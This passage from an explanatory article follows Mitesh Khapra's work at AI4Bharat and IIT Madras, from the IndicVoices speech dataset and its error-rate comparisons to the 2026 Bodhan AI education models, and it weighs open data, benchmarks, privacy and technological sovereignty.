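By then, the collection had reached roughly the planned number of districts. Transcription was further behind, at a little over half of Javed and colleagues' eventual goal of 20,000 hours.

The lab also reused the recordings for text-to-speech, which requires cleaner audio than speech recognition does. *IndicVoices-R* (2024) restored part of the collection to a higher quality. The resulting dataset has 10,496 speakers and between 9 and 175 hours of audio per language.

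### The effect on recognition errors

To find out what the data was worth, Javed and colleagues trained a speech-recognition model, IndicASR, on the transcribed part of IndicVoices alone. This gave it between 10 and 102 hours per language. They measured word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S is the number of words the system gets wrong, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds, and N the number the speaker said. If someone says ten words and the system gets one wrong and leaves out another, the rate is 20 percent. A system that adds many words can have a rate above 100 percent.

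The test used about five hours of speech per language from people whose voices were not in the training data. The table gives error rates in percent for seven of the 22 languages. A dash means the system did not support the language.

| Language | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI (Whisper) | Meta (MMS) | IndicASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 20.5 | 27.2 | 34.0 | 38.9 | 15.0 |
| Gujarati | 22.4 | 54.7 | 60.5 | 42.1 | 21.4 |
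| Bengali | – | 33.6 | 93.2 | 44.4 | 15.9 |
| Tamil | 58.9 | 61.2 | 78.4 | 75.4 | 31.2 |
| Malayalam | 78.2 | 62.3 | 148.6 | 76.8 | 40.5 |
| Dogri | – | – | – | 77.6 | 33.3 |
| Bodo | – | – | – | – | 25.9 |

IndicASR made the fewest errors in every language, and in Bengali and Tamil it made about half as many as the best competitor. The margin was smallest in Gujarati, for which it had only 15 hours of training speech.

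The comparison favored IndicASR, however, because its training and test recordings came from the same project, with the same prompts, kinds of phone and spelling rules, all of which were new to the other systems. The researchers did not test IndicASR on recordings from other projects, or train the same model on older data to measure how much IndicVoices added. The gaps are probably too large for familiarity to explain entirely, but it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to other speech.

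They also published only one average per language, because they lacked computing power. They had worked to include older people and people without schooling, but the averages did not show whether IndicASR transcribed these speakers as accurately as young graduates.

### Courts, farms and the TIME list

By 2025 several public services used the lab's models. Business Standard names the Supreme Court's SUVAS system, which translates judgments into regional languages, and Kisan e-Mitra, a chatbot that gives farmers information. Farmers can also call voice bots in their own language about problems with subsidies, according to Entrepreneur India. The National Payments Corporation of India uses the lab's speech recognition for payments by voice. AI4Bharat says its transliteration software helps the Reserve Bank of India search for names, a problem similar to the one Khapra had worked on as an intern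 at Microsoft. None of these accounts gives numbers of users or error rates. Error rates would matter most for the court, because a mistranslated judgment could mislead the people it affects.

In August 2025 TIME named Khapra among the Innovators in *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025*, with a profile by Tharin Pillay. According to the profile, as quoted by the news site Connected to India, AI4Bharat supplies 80 percent of Bhashini's data, and nearly every Indian start-up working on voice technology for the country's languages relies on AI4Bharat's datasets in some way.

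The 80 percent figure is plausible, since Bhashini paid IIT Madras to be its data unit. But neither Javed and colleagues nor the lab's description of its work for Bhashini gives a percentage, and TIME does not specify whether the figure counts hours of speech, sentences or datasets.

The claim about start-ups is even harder to check. The IndicVoices download page has shown almost 14,000 downloads in a month, which suggests wide use, but AIKosh has recorded only 50 in total. Neither figure shows how many of the users were Indian voice companies. TIME also wrote that the project took researchers to almost 500 districts, while the lab gives the number as more than 400 on its own pages.

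### Who gains from open data

Google and Meta can use IndicVoices on the same terms as a start-up in Chennai, and Khapra welcomes this. If big technology companies use the data to improve their models in Hindi or Marathi, he told TIME, "it benefits the country at large". He also credits open datasets with changing Indian research. Fifteen years ago, he said, an average doctoral student in language technology would work on English, but now he sees Indian students working on Indian problems.

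The main objection concerns who keeps the profits. Indian taxpayers and donors paid for the recordings, and the speakers got half a day's wage. A foreign company can use them to train a closed model, sell it to Indians and give nothing back except a credit. Equal access to the data could even widen such a company's lead, because it can spend far more on computing than an Indian start-up. Discussing the effort to build a large general-purpose AI model in India, Khapra himself said that a country that never learned to do this would remain in a "perpetually dependent position".

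A ban on commercial use would be a poor remedy because it would shut out Indian start-ups too. Gala and colleagues criticized Meta for restricting its translation models in this way. The lab has also benefited from work that foreign companies shared openly. About 85 million of the sentence pairs in BPCC came from Meta's translation project, and the IndicVoices teams made their recordings with an open-source app from Microsoft. Charging only large companies would answer the objection more directly, but the lab would have to find out who was using its data and enforce the terms.

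Khapra's argument is most convincing for Hindi and Marathi, the languages he mentioned, which have enough speakers to repay a company's investment. It is weaker for the smallest languages, because free recordings make them cheaper to add but do not create a market for them. In the 2024 speech tests, none of the systems from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta supported Bodo, Kashmiri, Konkani, Manipuri or Santali.

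## The Wadhwani School, CeRAI and Bodhan AI, 2024 to 2026

As of December 2026, Khapra is a professor at the Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI, which IIT Madras founded in 2024. The IIT Madras staff page also lists him as Mindtree Faculty Fellow. TIME called him an associate professor in August 2025, and Josh Talks' *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026) called him a professor a year later, so he was probably promoted in between.

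He is also principal investigator of AI4Bharat and Bodhan AI, according to Free Press Journal's *Bodhan AI, IIT Madras & NVIDIA Launch Open AI Models* (2026). Bodhan AI is a government-backed centre for AI in education. Through it, Khapra has moved from supplying language data to building software for schools.

### Responsible AI and the testing of models

IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) studies the ethics and governance of AI. In November 2026 the institute's director, V. Kamakoti, released the centre's paper *A Frugal AI Framework for India* at an industry conclave on AI governance (Deccan Chronicle, *IIT-M Researchers Moot ‘Frugal AI’ Model For India*, 2026).

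Khapra's own work on such questions has largely been about how researchers test AI systems. Developers often use one language model to mark the answers of another, because this costs much less than paying people. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), Sumanth Doddapaneni, Mohammed Safi Ur Rahman Khan, Sshubam Verma and Khapra examined whether the models doing the marking detect mistakes. They deliberately damaged good text, as in the 2018 study of question-writing programs.

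They produced 2,400 damaged answers with 22 kinds of flaw, such as a wrong number or an ignored instruction. Each flaw affected factual accuracy, instruction-following, coherence or reasoning. The five models they tested as judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time on average, but judges did better when they had a reference answer. The result still matters for Bodhan AI, which relies on automatic judges for some of its figures, although newer models may well be better judges.

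Khan now studies whether models treat Indian users equally. He told the IIT Madras magazine Shaastra, for its article *AI for India* (2026), that he asks whether a less educated person who phrases a question differently gets an equally good answer. He and his colleagues also built Indic-Bias, a benchmark that compares models' answers to questions relevant to different communities and religions.

Khapra has raised a similar concern about speech recognition. In the Josh Talks report, he argued that a fair test needs a balance of men and women and of age groups, and should not penalize a system for a legitimate alternative spelling.

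### A national centre for AI in education

India's February 2025 budget set aside 500 crore rupees (about $58 million at the time) for a centre of excellence in AI for education. The Ministry of Education placed the centre at IIT Madras under the name IIT Madras Bodhan AI Foundation. Its national mandate is to develop "responsible, scalable and India-first AI solutions for education", according to an IIT Madras press release (2026).

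Education minister Dharmendra Pradhan launched Bodhan AI on February 12, 2026, at a two-day conclave in Delhi. The Ministry of Education's *Bharat Bodhan AI Conclave 2026 kicks off at Bharat Mandapam* (2026) describes Bodhan AI's main project, the Bharat EduAI Stack, as an open architecture on which others can build learning software. The government wants the stack to become digital public infrastructure, a shared, publicly backed system on which governments and companies build their own services.

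IIT Madras announced that any organisation hoping to run pilots with the centre, or connect its products to the shared stack, would first have to take part in the conclave. Companies and schools had from January 21 to January 29 to respond to the call for proposals.

At the conclave, Khapra said that good education depends on good teaching and content, personalised practice, and prompt, patient feedback. He said AI could now deliver all three "for every citizen, in every language" (Asianet Newsable, 2026). The claim was ambitious, as the centre had not yet released its first models.

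Bodhan AI also aims to train one million teachers by 2027. DT Next reported that the programme covers lesson planning, assessment, administrative work and preparing material in several languages. Khapra said it would go beyond basic awareness and promote practical use in classrooms. Bodhan AI planned to pilot the programme in state schools and two networks of central government schools, then open the first public course on Teachers' Day, September 5, 2026.

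### The four models

On September 4, 2026, Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat released four models for Indian languages. Khapra had introduced one of them, Indic-Transcribe, in August, according to Business Today's *From Hindi to regional accents* (2026). The models are open-weight, so anyone who accepts the licence can download and adapt them. Customers can also pay to use them on Bodhan AI's servers.

The language counts below come from Vishnukumar (2026), in *IIT Madras’ Bodhan AI, AI4Bharat launches four open models for Indian languages*. The base models and prices come from Sankrityayan (2026), in *Bodhan AI Releases Four Indic Models for OCR, Translation and Speech*.

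| Model | Task | Languages | Base model | Hosted price in rupees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indic-Transcribe | Speech recognition | 27 | NVIDIA's Canary | 0.10 per minute |
| Indic-Speak | Speech generation | 23 | Meta's Llama 3.2 | 6 per 10,000 characters |
| Indic-Translate | Translation | 22, to and from English | Google's Gemma 4 | 0.20 per 10,000 output tokens (word fragments) |
| IndicOCR | Text recognition from images | 23 | Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 | 0.20 per image |

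Indic-Transcribe has an encoder that converts sound into lists of numbers and a decoder that uses them to write the transcript one word fragment at a time. Bodhan AI adapted NVIDIA's encoder and trained a new decoder. The training audio totaled 1.3 million hours, more than 100 times the transcribed part of IndicVoices, but much of it was synthetic speech or had only rough labels.

There are two versions. Core covers 25 languages and writes each in its own script. Flex covers 27 and can also write in Latin letters or mix scripts, so that English words in a Hindi sentence stay in English.

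Accounts differ on which NVIDIA model Bodhan AI adapted. The Week reported that it had "post-trained" Nemotron 3.5 ASR, meaning it trained NVIDIA's finished speech model further on Indian languages, dialects and accents. But Bodhan AI's download pages for the two versions, *Indic-Transcribe-core* and *Indic-Transcribe-flex*, both list Canary-1b-v2 as the base. The Nemotron model is half the size of Canary-1b-v2 and designed for live transcription, according to DeepInfra's *Nemotron 3.5 ASR Streaming Multilingual 0.6b*. Bodhan AI may have used it for Indic-Transcribe-lite, a real-time version mentioned on the Flex page.

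### How accurate is the speech model?

Bodhan AI tested its speech models on Voice of India, a benchmark of 536 hours of unscripted telephone conversation. The recordings come from 36,691 speakers in 675 districts and cover 15 languages. The benchmark measures word error rate and does not count alternative correct spellings as errors.

The table compares Core with Saaras v3 from Sarvam AI (Pratyush Kumar's company), Google's Gemini 3 Pro and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2. All figures are percentages, and lower is better. The last row averages the 14 languages that appear in both sources.

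| Language | Core | Saaras v3 | Gemini 3 Pro, per Bodhan AI | Gemini 3 Pro, per Josh Talks | Scribe v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.5 | 3.8 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Bengali | 4.3 | 5.2 | 10.3 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| Tamil | 9.0 | 9.1 | 15.5 | 11.7 | 15.4 |
| Odia | 8.7 | 11.1 | 25.7 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| Bhojpuri | 13.3 | 17.9 | 24.1 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| Chhattisgarhi | 13.6 | 14.0 | 19.6 | 13.4 | 14.2 |
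| Average of 14 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 18.3 | 12.6 | 14.3 |

The two sources have identical figures for Saaras in every shared language, but very different ones for Gemini 3 Pro. Its error rate in Hindi is twice as high on Bodhan AI's page as in the Josh Talks report. Different settings or a later run might explain the difference. With Josh Talks' figures, Core's average lead over Gemini shrinks from almost 10 points to about 4, and Gemini is slightly ahead in Chhattisgarhi.

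Bodhan AI's page also overstates Core's lead over Sarvam's Saaras. It lists average error rates across all 15 languages of 8.7 for Core and 10.7 for Saaras. Core's average matches its individual scores, but the individual scores for Saaras average 10.1. Core still has the lower error rate in every language.

These results are promising but not independent. Josh Talks did not include Bodhan AI's models among the 13 systems it tested, so the scores for Core come from its developer. The benchmark itself is a joint project with AI4Bharat and IIT Madras (Josh Talks, 2026).

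Voice of India also leaves out nine of the 22 scheduled languages, including Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri and Santali. Core supports all nine, but the benchmark does not measure how well it handles them. These are among the languages in which AI4Bharat had the most trouble collecting speech.

Flex also often fails to identify some spoken languages, which would affect a tutor that has to work out which language a child is speaking. It identified Tamil and Malayalam correctly 98 percent of the time, but Hindi only 26 percent and Bhojpuri 5 percent. Bodhan AI therefore advises developers to specify the language whenever they know it.

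### Translation, handwriting and synthetic voices

Indic-Translate can translate a whole document at once and keep its headings, tables and equations in place. Bodhan AI's *Indic Translate* describes a test on 500 documents in which two AI judges, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6, compared it with Sarvam Translate. To pass, a translation had to score at least 75 out of 100 and preserve the meaning and formatting. Gemini passed 63 percent of Indic-Translate's documents and 30 percent of Sarvam's, while GPT-5.6 passed 38 and 16 percent respectively.

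Both judges favored the new model, but they disagreed widely about how many of its translations were good enough. Khapra's 2024 study gives reason to be cautious about both figures. Human evaluators have not yet assessed the current release. When they compared 2,200 sentences from the previous release with Sarvam's, they preferred Sarvam's in 27 percent of cases and the previous release's in 25 percent, and rated the rest equally good or equally poor. In an unfinished comparison of whole documents, however, they gave Bodhan AI's previous release 80.6 out of 100 and Sarvam's model 75.3.

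For single sentences, AI4Bharat's IndicTrans2 from 2023 often remains the better choice. On the lab's IN22 benchmark, it scored higher than Indic-Translate for 21 of the 22 languages when translating into English and for 14 when translating from English. Indic-Translate's main advantage is with longer documents and text that mixes languages or uses Latin letters. Sankrityayan notes that it still translates between two Indian languages through English.

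IndicOCR read 86.2 percent of words correctly on Bodhan AI's own test of printed text in 22 Indian languages and English. It can read handwriting in English and only 12 of the 22 Indian languages, and Bodhan AI calls the quality "still a work in progress".

To test Indic-Speak, Bodhan AI had the model read 15,000 mixed-language sentences aloud twice. Software transcribed the recordings, and an AI judge checked whether the transcripts kept the original words. The judge gave about 93 percent of the readings the top grade. The test measures whether the content is correct, not whether the voice sounds natural, and it covers only ten languages.

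### Software for students and teachers

Bodhan AI launched two applications alongside the models. One, Student Tutor Bot, is for Classes 6 to 12 and follows the national and state curricula. Students can ask questions by text or voice in 22 languages. The bot explains textbook material, takes students through problems step by step and sets assessments. It uses the results to adjust later lessons.

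Teacher Assistant Bot drafts lesson plans, worksheets and quizzes, and evaluates uploaded student work against criteria the teacher sets. Teachers can edit or reject anything it produces. Both applications will be free for students, teachers and partner state governments, according to Free Press Journal.

Voice input could help children who find typing in English difficult, but trials in schools would be needed to show whether pupils learn more. Low transcription error rates are not enough to show this, because a tutor can transcribe a question perfectly and still explain the answer badly.

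The software also raises privacy concerns because it will collect information about children's speech, mistakes and progress. In February, Bodhan AI described a system in which data "continuously improves models and outcomes". The Week reported that at the September launch, Bodhan AI promised to anonymise data and comply with national rules on education data. Anonymising a recording of a child takes more than removing the name, because the voice can identify the speaker.

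### Khapra's case for a shared layer

Khapra's main argument for Bodhan AI is that schools, companies and state governments should not each have to build the same language technology. He wants "one common layer that can power all Edu AI in India". A small company could then build a science tutor in Odia without first collecting thousands of hours of Odia speech.

This is a good argument for the basic models, which cost a lot to develop and little to copy. At 0.10 rupees a minute, an hour of transcription costs 6 rupees. The argument is weaker for the applications, because a free tutor from a government-backed centre will compete with companies that sell tutoring, even though Khapra says that Bodhan AI wants "to build with the ecosystem, not compete with it".

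The licence for the speech models lets companies use them in their own products for free, but most need written permission to offer them to others as a hosted service. A company whose product passes 500 million monthly users or $250 million in annual revenue needs a separate commercial licence. These limits partly address the objection about who profits from publicly funded work, although the IndicVoices recordings have no such limits. The licence also forbids mass surveillance, voice cloning without consent and AI companions that foster emotional dependency.

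Sarvam AI is both a partner and a rival in this work. Asianet Newsable described the February launch as a joint effort with Sarvam. Kumar spoke at the conclave and predicted that AI might do all the programming at the world's top companies by the end of 2026. He said India's particular problem would be keeping 1.4 billion people in productive and satisfying work. AI4Bharat had earlier helped build Sarvam's translation model, according to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-Translate*, and IndicOCR uses a Sarvam component that splits text into pieces.

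### Is it sovereign?

Khapra also argues that putting Bodhan AI within India's public infrastructure will keep the technology "sovereign, inclusive, and designed for public good". AI is sovereign if a country can build, run and govern it without depending on foreign suppliers. Shaastra reported that in June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, which prompted calls in India for independent systems. A school service that relied entirely on such a model could suddenly stop working.

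Core made about half as many errors as Gemini 3 Pro in Odia and Kannada, and its weights can run on an Indian government server. But Gemini 3 Pro already comes close to Core in Hindi and Chhattisgarhi, and it is no longer Google's newest model. As global models keep improving in Indian languages, public money spent on Indian models may soon look wasted. The case for that spending is strongest in languages where global companies have the least to gain, so the missing test results for Bodo and Santali are especially important.

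At the September launch, Balaraman Ravindran, head of the Wadhwani School, said that India had to go "beyond adapting existing models to Indian languages" and develop models that understand its languages, contexts and educational needs. That may be a sensible long-term aim, but all four models in this release adapt existing foreign ones.

The other main objection is that the "sovereign" models depend on foreign technology. Press coverage focused on NVIDIA, whose software Bodhan AI also uses to train and run its models, but the base models come from Google, Meta and Alibaba as well. Sarvam also built its translation model on Google's Gemma 3, according to Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3*.

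Shaastra describes some dependence on other countries as unavoidable. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who leads BharatGen, a government-funded AI project at IIT Bombay, told the magazine that India must control the data, architecture, training process and values. Bodhan AI controls much of the data and the later training, but it took most of the architecture from abroad.

Because the weights are open, Bodhan AI could keep running and improving its copy of NVIDIA's speech models if NVIDIA stopped publishing them. But Sashikumaar Ganesan of the Indian Institute of Science warned in the same article that companies may stop sharing their models once they have gathered enough data and feedback from users. Bodhan AI would then have to train its next base model from scratch, at much greater cost, or fall behind the companies whose models it now adapts.
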